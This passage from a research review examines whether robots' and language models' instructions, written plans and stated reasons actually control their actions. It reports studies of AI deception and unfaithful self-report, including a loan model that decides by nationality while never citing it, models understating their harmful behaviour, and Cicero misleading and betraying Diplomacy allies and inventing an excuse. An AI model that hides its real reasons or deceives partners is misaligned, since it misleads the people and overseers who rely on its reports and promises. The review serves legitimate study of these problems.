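| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

This is evidence of control, since the images and instructions were identical in all three rows. The same sentence guides the arm towards the object by one route and towards a remembered place by the other. When the direct route was blocked but the objects were in their usual places, the model still reached the right one in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes lead to the same spot in that case, so the standard test can't distinguish between them.

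### Adding instructions that the robot could have followed

If narrow data are the problem, the obvious remedy is to pair each view with several instructions and a different movement for each. Recording all of them would be expensive. Glossop and colleagues' method, CAST, generates them from existing recordings. For mobile robots, whose recordings came without instructions, it takes four steps:

1. A program cuts each recording where the robot turns sharply, and labels every piece with one of six short commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
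2. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes hindsight instructions for the whole recording. It then discards those that conflict with the sequence of short commands.
3. At the cuts, the model proposes something else the robot could have done from there, along with a short command to match. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the alternative might be to go to a door on the left, with the command "turn left".
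4. A simpler policy, trained on the pieces from the first step, turns the short command and the camera image into eight steps of movement. The program attaches these to the recording as an alternative ending.

The simpler policy follows short commands reliably because a program computed them from the movements. "Turn left" is paired with a left turn whatever the camera shows, so the policy has to use the words. The last two steps reverse hindsight relabelling by starting with the sentence and producing a movement to fit it. CAST can't produce camera images of places the robot never went, so it trains only on movements that begin from a real image.

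The navigation data contained 16,000 recordings, with 65,000 hindsight labels and 86,000 alternative endings. Eleven people checked 440 of the labels and judged about 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the alternative ones correct. A typical error was describing a robot as following a path it had left. Some of the alternative endings would probably have led to a collision.

Glossop and colleagues trained two otherwise identical VLAs, one on the hindsight labels alone and one on the alternative endings as well. They tested both on 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen and a park, with five trials of each. Adding the alternative endings raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The VLA trained on hindsight labels alone moved competently but largely ignored its instructions. It could complete "move between the rows of chairs" because avoiding the chairs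 was enough. This is the most direct evidence that hindsight labels on narrow behaviour don't teach a robot to follow instructions.

The second VLA also had more movements to learn from, which may explain part of its advantage. Training a third VLA on the same alternative endings, but with their instructions shuffled, would show how much. Results from a robot arm suggest that the pairing of instructions with movements itself matters. With 500,000 alternative instructions and movements added to its training data, the arm succeeded twice as often when there were several objects on the table, but no more often when the scene left only one plausible task. Without the added data, it wavered between objects such as the pot and the cloth.

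CAST's robot was less reliable when a person walked in front of it. On six hallway tasks, its success rate fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and from 63% to 43% at night. It often avoided the person but then failed to return to its task. An instruction can evidently steer the first few metres without controlling the rest. Glossop and colleagues suspect the cause is slow processing or the lack of images of alternative routes.

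### Repairs that use the same recordings

Other methods try to strengthen the influence of the words without adding behaviour. Fang and colleagues' Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) computes one movement with the instruction, a_g, and one without it, a_0, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_0 + ω · (a_g − a_0).

If the instruction shifts the hand 2 cm to the left and ω is 1.5, CAG shifts it 3 cm. On LIBERO-CF, CAG raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%. When a separately trained policy without language supplied a_0, the rate was 46.3%.

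CAG exaggerates everything the instruction does, including the pull towards a remembered place. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on alphabet soup that had been moved, π0.5 reached the soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21. Most of the time it grasped the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Their own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), treats the two routes separately. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random numbers and repeatedly shifting them in a predicted direction v. With v_g for the part of v that depends on the route through the image, and v_d for the part that depends on the direct route, PSG uses

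v + 5 · v_g − v_d

instead of v. It helps only if the route through the image has the right location. With PSG, the robot reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 attempts, up from none, but it did no better with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right bottle.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two methods that require training. APT first trains the part of the model that generates movement, because starting it from random values favours policies that ignore language. RSS strengthens the instruction's effect relative to a prediction made without the instruction.

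| Method | Original tasks: success | Objects moved: right one reached | New instruction, same scene: right object reached | New instruction, same scene: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, unchanged | 96.7% | 62.6% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| π0.5 with CAG | 87.7% | 61.1% | 47.7% | 32.1% |
| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2% | 76.5% | 50.4% | 34.3% |
| APT | 96.1% | 54.9% | 50.1% | 30.9% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 78.7% | 58.8% | 37.1% |

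PSG's figures may be slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose its settings using some of the starting positions they later tested on. APT and RSS are separately trained models, so their rows don't isolate the effect of the repair. Even the best of the five completed little more than a third of the new instructions.

Two other proposals change the training objective. LangForce rewards a policy when its actions reveal something about the instruction that the scene doesn't. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces the shortcut to the early layers of the network, where visual cues associated with a task bias the computation towards that task. Its remedy, task scrubbing, increases the relative influence of language during training without removing anything from the image.

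None of these methods adds recordings in which a different instruction led to a different movement. If each training scene had only one task, they can only bring out what the model learned from other scenes or from its earlier training. That can be a lot, as with the milk, or almost nothing, as with the barbecue sauce. CAST creates the missing pairs, but many of them are wrong.

### Editing the robot's written plan

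Some VLAs write a short plan before each movement, and one would like to know whether the plan guides the arm. *DualVLA* (2025) has a judge rate from 0 to 10 how consistent a robot's reasoning is with its actions. A high score establishes only that the two match. The bound applies here as well. With m for the plan,

I(a; m | o, g) ≤ H(m | o, g).

If the scene and the command already determine what the plan will be, the policy loses nothing by ignoring it.

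DeepThinkVLA writes a new plan before every ten steps of movement and reads both the plan and the command. Trinh and colleagues used a program to swap object names in the command, the plan or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts in each condition on the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't identify the task.

| Command | Plan | Success at the original task |
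|---|---|---|
| Original | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Original | The robot's own, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | The robot's own, based on the swapped command | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | The one it writes for the original command | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the best evidence in this field that a written plan can control a robot. With the same scenes and commands, changing the plan raised success by 47.8 percentage points and improved it on all ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues had specified this test in advance and predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of the first row. It fell 38 points short, so the plan did not completely override the command.

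The second row is harder to interpret. Swapping the names lowered success by 20.8 points, but success was scored only on the original task, so the drop doesn't show whether the robot did what the altered plan described. Trinh and colleagues watched five of these attempts. Three succeeded, and in the other two the robot went for the object named in the altered plan.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, edited the same model's plans and found almost no effect. They left the command intact and used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the textures, lighting and surrounding objects. Each condition covered the same 100 attempts.

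| Plan given to the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| A correct one | 89% |
| Its own, with the wrong objects | 87% |
| Its own, with actions reversed ("grasp" to "release") | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

With 100 attempts, differences of this size could be due to chance, and a real effect of up to about 10 points could have gone unnoticed. The edits changed the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited cases, but not towards what the new text said.

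Karnik and colleagues also compared the robot's unedited plans with its finger movements. About 81% of the plans called for a grasp or a release. During the next ten steps, the fingers moved as planned in 9.0% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and did not move noticeably in 76.1%. The lack of movement proves little, because a plan may include a grasp long before the robot reaches the object. The opposite movements are stronger evidence of a mismatch. When the plan called for a release, the robot closed its fingers nearly three times as often as it opened them.

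Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the choice of tasks. In earlier runs, Trinh and colleagues had swapped the names in plans across all four suites, which lowered scores by 19.3 points on the Goal suite but only 3.2 on the Object suite, where the scene makes the task obvious. The average drop over the four was about 8 points. For wrong objects, Karnik and colleagues' margin of error runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, so if their attempts covered the suites evenly, the choice of tasks doesn't quite explain the whole difference. The edits also differed, since Trinh and colleagues renamed every object on a list wherever a plan mentioned it. The results suggest that DeepThinkVLA's plan can influence which object the arm goes to, mainly when the command and the scene leave that unclear, but has little effect on when the fingers close.

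Other models depend more heavily on their plans. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which GraspVLA was given a plan for one task and a command for another. It carried out the plan's task in 94.2% of trials and the command's task in none. They also cite work by Zawalski and colleagues, in which using a person's feedback to rewrite a robot's plan raised its success rate on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

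#### A car that brakes when its plan is corrected

Karnik and colleagues found a clearer effect in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one example, the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow while its plan referred to the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted a plan that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop.

They then corrected plans automatically with a second model, TRUST, without changing the driving model. TRUST uses the camera images and the unfinished plan to estimate the probability that the plan will turn out correct, and favours better next words when that probability is low. A vision-language model judged 75.9% of plans correct before this correction and 90.0% after. In the 300 simulated drives where the car had originally strayed furthest from the reference route, collisions fell from 46 to 32.

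Since only the text differed, the text must have influenced the driving. But more accurate text was not enough by itself, because choosing the best of four finished plans raised accuracy to 85.9% without changing the number of collisions. Karnik and colleagues also report that statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and that the total change in speed after these statements went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If these speed changes are totals over all the statements, the car slowed on average by less than a hundredth of a metre per second after each one, so the collisions are the better evidence.

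With DeepThinkVLA, the same method raised the accuracy of claims about what the gripper was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, while the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. It turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. The text had some effect on the arm, but the effect did not follow from the text's meaning.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that reasoning helps when learning it improves the model's internal representations, and its recipe leaves the reasoning out some of the time. A robot trained this way could perform better even if its written plans don't control its actions. In *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), a model learned to write down which block was the answer to a question before reaching for one. This recovered some of its ability to choose the right block, but the arm didn't reliably go to the block named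 in the text.

### Choosing movements that fit the plan

A separate check can compensate when a policy doesn't follow its own plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements the "embodied Chain-of-Thought faithfulness gap". While the robot runs, its method keeps the plan fixed and selects, from several candidate movements, one that follows the plan. TRUST instead compares the plan with the scene, so it would approve a correct plan even if the fingers then didn't follow it.

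Selection can work well if the policy sometimes proposes a movement that fits the plan. If each candidate has a 30% chance of fitting, the chance that at least one of eight independent candidates fits is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. But a policy that nearly always returns to the scene's old task may propose eight versions of the same mistake. Checking the candidates also requires judging where a movement will lead before the robot makes it, which is harder than describing a finished attempt.

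With such a check, replacing the plan changes which movement the robot makes, so the policy and the check together let the sentence control the behaviour, even if the sentence has little effect on the movements the policy proposes. Mistaken plans also control the behaviour. *Do What You Say* assumes that the plan is often correct or easy to correct, but Karnik and colleagues' judge found errors in 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's plans, in scenes chosen because the model's plans had contradicted one another. If a plan wrongly states that the robot is holding the pot, a strict check would make the robot try to put the pot on the stove with an empty gripper.

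## Can an agent learn to say why it acted?

A recording is enough to check the sentence "I turned left", but not "I turned left because a wall blocked the path", since the agent might have turned left there without the wall. A describer working from recordings can therefore accurately report what an agent did, but has to guess why.

### Reasons that people find convincing

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a program to give reasons for moves in the arcade game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a busy road and a river of floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played and matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. The researchers used these to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable remark for any move. They then trained a translation network to turn a move, and the board before and after it, into a remark. On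 examples kept out of training, the network's remarks fitted the right rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common kind of remark would have been right at most 20% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with what a player might have said. Ehsan and colleagues also showed 53 participants videos of three robots doing the same task in the same way. One gave the network's reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical utilities. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers. One wrote that the reasons let them "get into" the robot's mind. But the robots differed only in what they displayed, so the rankings can't show whether the reasons were true. For an agent trained by Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated value,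 the numerical utilities would have been closest to the actual cause of its actions.

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a similar network directly on over 2,000 remarks by 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it. One version of the network received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, and another the whole board. In a study, 128 people rated both versions' remarks higher than randomly chosen remarks but lower than the best human ones. Another 65 people compared the two versions directly. The remarks based on the whole board gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, while 15 preferred the other version. The majorities were similar when participants imagined a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

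Ehsan and colleagues found that a Q-learning agent could play well when it saw only a limited area. Such an agent can't have moved because of a log outside that area, even if people like an explanation that mentions the log. Human players made the moves in the rated videos, so the ratings don't test explanations of a trained agent's decisions.

Better ratings would not solve the problem, because the network's input contains nothing about how the agent chose. The network receives only the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left. Suppose two agents step right as a car approaches from the left. One has learned to avoid cars, while the other always steps right on that row. The network would explain both moves the same way, perhaps by mentioning the car, and the explanation would be wrong for the second agent. By Davidson's standard, the car explains a move only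 if it helped to cause the move. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the network's explanations need not reveal how the agent decided. They wanted quick explanations that non-experts could understand, and suggest adding other tools when accuracy matters more.

### What the agent expected to happen

A trained value function doesn't always reveal the outcome an agent was aiming for. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) illustrate this in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with an agent at a fork where each route can earn a reward of 2. The fork has a value of 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so the route can't be recovered from that number.

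According to the general theorem, if a task has several optimal policies, no explanation produced after training can be guaranteed to recover the intended outcome. The proof supports a narrower conclusion because it considers only a single value. Someone with the full table of values and a map could follow the best action from each position, and only ties would remain unclear.

A different example makes the difficulty more serious. Suppose a yellow flag is worth 2, a blue one 3 and a red one 1, and the agent gives turning left a value of 2. At least two expectations fit:

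| What the agent expects after turning left | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow flag for certain | 1 · 2 | 2 |
| The blue or the red flag, equally likely | ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 | 2 |

A map of the field would resolve this only if training had taught the agent where the left turn leads.

Yau and colleagues therefore record the expectations during learning. Next to each value Q(s, a), the agent keeps a belief map H(s, a), which holds the expected number of later visits to every combination of state and action, discounted if they lie further ahead. After each step, the map changes by the same rule as the value, with a mark for the current visit in place of the reward:

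H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [1_{s,a} + γ · H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, 1_{s,a} is the mark, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest value there. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives exactly Q(s, a). This is guaranteed only if the values and maps are stored in tables that start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action. The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, which start from random numbers, though the maps still gave usable approximations in the experiments.

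In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of records stopped drawing cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it expected to go over 21 more often than a well-trained agent did. Simulating its play would have shown what happened when it drew a card, but not what it had learned to expect. Yau and colleagues name hindsight experience replay as one source of such mismatches between expectation and outcome. In the earlier example of the safe and risky routes, storing the 25 lucky walks twice raised the estimated value of the risky route from 1/2 to 2/3. A belief map trained on the same records would show that the agent expected to reach the flag two times in three, although it would arrive only half the time.

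Yau and colleagues call these expectations intentions, but a belief map doesn't distinguish aims from side effects. A belief map for Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance money, would include the destruction of Alice's car. Looking only at rewarded outcomes would remove the car, but it would also remove intended steps that earn no reward themselves, such as touching a flag to open a gate. Ward and colleagues' test of guaranteeing an outcome can distinguish such steps from side effects. Yau and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out experiments like this, because they use more than the values. It also doesn't rule out examining a network's internal activations or asking an agent that plans in words.

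### Language models and the reasons in their text

A language model can produce both an action and an explanation, and it is trained on a vast amount of text by people who had reasons for what they wrote. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that such a model represents intentions "in a specific, narrow sense": when predicting the next word, it sometimes infers what the writer of the preceding text believes, wants or intends, and these inferences influence the words it generates.

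Andreas illustrates the claim with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who wrote them. A simple classifier could identify the type of writer 98% of the time from the model's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the model's initial state to the average for the first type, 89% of what it generated fitted that type's beliefs. The model's representation of the writer therefore affected the text it generated.

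The model as a whole still has no consistent beliefs, because it may contradict itself from one article to the next. Andreas does not claim that language models are like people in any general sense, and he stresses that the evidence from real models covers only narrow aspects of belief and intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly allows that a model may have something like communicative intentions "in a limited sense" when it takes steps towards a goal given in its prompt.

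When asked why it took an action, a language model can therefore write what a person with sensible reasons would write. Those reasons may belong to a plausible writer the model infers from the conversation, and may have played no part in the action.

Andreas also notes that a model starts out uncommitted to any particular writer, and that each sampled word narrows the possibilities. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments where this matters. When a secret choice was already in the context, two models reported it correctly in all 160 cases. Without one, there was no choice yet for them to retrieve. The researchers then let random sampling pick a choice and added it to the conversation. The model's later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations supported whichever choice had come up at random. But when the context had supplied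 both a choice and a reason, the model gave that reason.

#### A loan officer that leaves out the deciding fact

The preliminary 2025 study *Do models say what they learn?* tested explanations written before the decision. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, to assess invented loan applications by writing its reasoning and then approving or rejecting the loan. In the main experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for approving every Canadian, rejecting every American and using the required format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

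After training, about 99.5% of the agent's decisions on 2,000 new applications followed nationality, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its answers, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the application. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it dismissed a yearly deficit of $1,090 as minor for the Canadian but treated it as a sign of financial strain for the American.

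The researchers next took 1,200 answers whose reasoning didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the application, kept the same reasoning and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. The reasoning therefore strongly influenced the decision, even though it left out nationality, which had determined both the reasoning and the original decision. An explanation can pass the test of replacing the sentence and still be wrong about why the agent acted.

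A reader commenting on *Do models say what they learn?* argued that the model had in effect settled the decision before writing, then used its own text as a convenient reminder. On this view, more varied training would teach it to look only at the nationality. The swap test can't rule this out, because it shows what happens to a decision after the text exists, not how the text came about. The stated reasons are inaccurate whether or not the reader is right.

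The choice of nationality may partly explain the result, since chat models have usually learned not to justify decisions by it. The researchers also trained the model to decide by gender, education, occupation and other characteristics. For most of these, the model still seldom gave the deciding characteristic as a reason, even when it mentioned it. For example, it mentioned gender in about 98% of its answers. Net income was the exception, but the model's reasoning about it made little sense. When trained to approve only applicants who spent more than they earned, the model called a $940 deficit insignificant and a $90 surplus too small to support a loan. Another language model, which judged whether the reasoning used the deciding fact, counted such answers as using it. The researchers tested only one model and describe the work as incomplete.

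### Why studies of self-reports disagree

Betley and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options or trying to make the user say a certain word. The examples never described the behaviour. The models could still describe it when asked, and could tell apart behaviours they had learned for different personas.

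The two studies' findings are compatible because the researchers asked for different things. Betley and colleagues asked for a general description of a learned tendency, while the loan researchers examined the reasons given for individual decisions. The loan researchers did not ask the model whether it favoured Canadians, and it might have answered correctly. Conversely, a model that describes itself as a risk-taker might cite an irrelevant detail to explain a particular gamble. The training also differed, since the loan model practised giving reasons other than nationality and was rewarded for the decisions that followed. Asking both kinds of model both kinds of question would show how much each difference matters.

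A correct self-description may also come from general knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their likely behaviour with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04 when researchers asked directly and 0.22 when they asked in which of two situations the behaviour was more likely. The little accuracy the models had seemed to come from knowledge about AI assistants in general. The models also understated harmful behaviour, but much less when asked about a generic assistant. This suggests that some false reports reflect a tendency to deny bad behaviour rather than a lack of information. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) addresses such denials by training models to make factual mistakes and admit them when asked.

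*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) likewise found little relation between how wordy models said they were and how many words they produced. The correlation was 0.12, with an uncertainty range of −0.23 to 0.47, so a moderate relation remains possible. These two studies probably disagree with Betley and colleagues partly because they looked at ordinary behaviour, while Betley and colleagues had trained a few distinctive tendencies into their models. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a model's self-report and behaviour agree most readily within one conversation, where the same prompt can influence both. Such agreement doesn't show that either caused the other.

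In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) used a stricter comparison. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. The first model predicted itself better, and its predictions changed when its behaviour changed, so it seems to have had some information that the other lacked. But as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, the first model could have worked out its answer internally and then reported it. That would let it predict what it will do without having any information about why.

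*Can LLMs Introspect?* also discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using random weights for features. The models then reported those weights fairly well. Knowledge of human preferences couldn't explain the reports, because the weights were random, and the models made the choices and the reports in separate conversations. Even so, the fine-tuning might have stored a fact about the models' preferences, which they later recalled without monitoring any decision. A report could then be correct without depending on the process that produced the choice.

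The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model named the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers this work, gives the example of a pattern for writing in capital letters. Lindsey requires such a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal state, and the model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output. He acknowledges that models' self-reports are often inaccurate. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later identified internal components that influence whether a model reports such a change and where it locates the change.

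These results show that a report can have the right cause. But detecting an inserted concept is much simpler than identifying which of many influences led to a decision, so the results provide little evidence about whether the loan model could have given the true reason.

### People also give reasons that were not causes

Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the processes behind their decisions and instead explain those decisions with whatever cause seems plausible. In experiments on what is now called choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

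*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns against concluding that people invent all their explanations. It cites a 2021 experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues that used a brain-computer interface to study choice blindness. Participants' reports depended both on internal evidence from the decision and on what they were told afterwards. People may also be able to report what they were paying attention to without knowing why it led to their decision.

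The human evidence indicates that a fluent, sincere explanation doesn't prove the speaker knows what caused the action, but it doesn't show that a machine's explanations are as good as a person's. When a Frogger player says she moved to avoid a truck, her listener can expect this to be roughly right, because people tend to avoid trucks for similar reasons. The same remark is less reliable from a network that generates explanations for a Q-learning agent, because the agent may have learned something no player would think of. Some of the players' remarks may also have been guesses, since they explained each move only after making it.

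*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested fifteen language models for choice blindness by asking each to choose between two responses and then telling it that it had chosen the other one. The model's original answer stayed in the conversation, so it could detect the swap by rereading the text. Correcting the false claim would therefore not show that the model had any access to how it had made the choice.

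### Training on reasons that someone has tested

A describer could test some reasons before using them as training data. If the remark is "I moved right because a truck was coming", a researcher can restore the game to the same moment without the truck and run the agent again. If the agent still moves right, the remark is probably wrong, although a second vehicle might have been enough to make it move. If the agent stays put, the truck made a difference. This test would be easy in Frogger, but testing a kitchen robot would require a good simulator or many attempts.

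A network trained on tested remarks could still learn only which reasons usually go with which boards. It would be accurate until the agent changed, then keep giving the old reasons. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this kind of shortcut "causal bypass", meaning that the report relies on signals correlated with its subject but not caused by it. They found that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports led to this problem. They instead changed a value inside the model during training and taught the model to report the changed value. Reports then became more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training examples.

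*Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about ordinary training. A model learned to explain its behaviour from a fixed set of explanations, while its behaviour drifted away from them. Its own explanations followed the drift, although it was not trained to update them. This result may differ from Tang and colleagues' because the models had to report different things. This model predicted how it would behave in altered situations. It could do this with the same internal process that produces its behaviour, so a change in that process would affect both. Tang and colleagues' models had to report an internal value, and running the decision again may not be enough to do that. An agent needs both abilities to say why it acted, because it has to identify what influenced it and represent what it would have done without that influence.

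## Can other agents rely on what an agent says it will do?

An agent that can describe its plans accurately may still gain by lying about them. Players of the board game Diplomacy face this temptation every turn. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. Players need allies because one player's unit can support another's attack, but no rule requires them to keep their promises.

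Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, plays Diplomacy by exchanging messages with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes a planner that chooses the moves and a language model that writes messages to fit them. The language model learned from 12.9 million messages that people exchanged in 40,408 online games.

### Attaching moves to messages

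To learn this, the model needed each training message paired with the moves it was about. The records contained the orders that players went on to submit. Pairing each message with those orders in hindsight would have been the easiest method, but it would have mislabelled messages whose senders lied or later changed plans. If England wrote "I'll support you into Holland" and then attacked, the model would have been trained on that sentence as an example of how to announce an attack.

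Bakhtin and colleagues therefore defined the intent of a message as the moves that sender and recipient would most probably make if the conversation ended there. They trained a separate model to predict two players' moves from their conversation, using only cases in which an automatic lie detector found no lie about those moves. To label a message with its intent, they gave this model the conversation up to that point, followed by an invented message confirming an agreement. On a small test set, the predicted moves matched the content of the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

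The dialogue model then learned p(y | x, z), the probability of a message y given the conversation and board x and the annotated moves z. During a game, the planner supplies z for the current turn. This consists of the move Cicero intends to make and, from the recipient's likely moves, the one that would help Cicero most. A model that imitates human play fills in the later turns.

Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan. A version that saw the board but not the plan reached 83%, probably because many messages commit the sender to very little.

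Several filters then remove unsuitable messages. One discards messages that make the intended moves less likely, but in a test on 1,013 messages it caught only 65% of the messages it should have. Another estimates how each message would affect Cicero's expected result and discards those that would worsen it, such as a message that tells France where Cicero will attack. So Cicero can hide an attack without writing anything false, and a partner who hears nothing hostile can't conclude that no attack is coming.

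### How much a promise weighs

Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits the latest version as its orders. A message can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it but conflict with the orders Cicero submits a few minutes later.

What Cicero has written does have some influence on its final choice. It picks the move a with the highest value of

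u(a) + λ · log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected value of the move, τ(a) is how probable the move would be for a human player after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. Suppose that, after a promise of support, τ is 90% for supporting and 1% for attacking. The second term then favours support by 0.003 · log 90, or about 0.0135. If u measures the expected share of the final score, Cicero will break the promise for a gain of about 1.4 percentage points. It uses a larger λ to predict other players, so it expects them to stay closer to what the conversation suggests than it does itself.

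Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who didn't know they were facing an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

These results don't show how much Cicero's messages contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games among copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages in each game. Copies that exchanged only messages about moves gained about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, than copies that sent random messages from old games (uncertainty range −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Messages may matter more in games with people, but Cicero's planning alone could explain much of its success.

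### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputed this, drawing on transcripts of its games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. It also agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, after a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes, Cicero told a human player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

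The two sides apply different standards. Cicero's developers tried to make each message match the moves Cicero planned at the time. Park and colleagues also require an agent to keep its commitments later, and they count systematically causing false beliefs as deception if it serves an end other than the truth.

Cicero's design may explain how it could send such messages without planning to deceive. The offer to defend England was about a possible later event, and the planner doesn't choose moves for later turns. The girlfriend remark wasn't about moves, so no plan could have made it true. These are guesses about individual messages, and the offer would have misled England just as badly whether or not Cicero planned to deceive.

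It takes more than a few transcripts to measure how often Cicero broke its promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues organised 24 games in which people filled 69 places and Cicero filled 99. The human players knew they were playing with an AI. They marked the lies among the messages they sent and the suspected lies among those they received. A program also extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the sender's final orders.

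| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% (53 of 6,960) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% (77 of 13,319) |

By this measure, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. But in a checked sample, only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. The percentages are also shares of all messages, including those that promised nothing. If one message in ten contained a specific promise, Cicero would have broken about 8% of its promises to people. The program can't detect a broken alliance, which is the kind of betrayal that Park and colleagues describe. Both accounts may therefore be right. Cicero seldom submitted orders that contradicted a specific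 promise, but it did turn on its allies.

The human players trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They were poor judges, since the senders had marked only five of the 162 suspected human messages as lies. Cicero persuaded people to change their move in 10.9% of its attempts, compared with 21.1% when people tried to persuade each other.

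### What "I will support you" is worth

Suppose half of all players cooperate and half defect. In past games, 90% of the cooperators and 30% of the defectors said "I will support you". Out of 100 players, 45 cooperators and 15 defectors said it, so a player who says it has a 45/60, or 75%, chance of cooperating, compared with 50% for players overall.

Defectors now notice that the sentence gets them help, and they learn to say it as often as cooperators do. Of the 90 players who say it, 45 cooperate, so the chance that a player who says it will cooperate is back at 50%. The sentence still means the same thing, and the cooperators behave as before, but hearing it no longer helps anyone decide whom to trust. A model trained on the old games would still estimate 75%, and more records from the same period would only make it more confident.

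If the model had learned only from truthful players, as Cicero's annotation model did, its data would have included the 45 cooperators and none of the 15 defectors, and it would expect support every time. Training only on truthful players is useful for working out what the sentence means, but not for predicting what the speaker will do. Cicero handles the two tasks separately. It predicts a player's move from both what people usually do after such a conversation and what that player would gain by doing something else.

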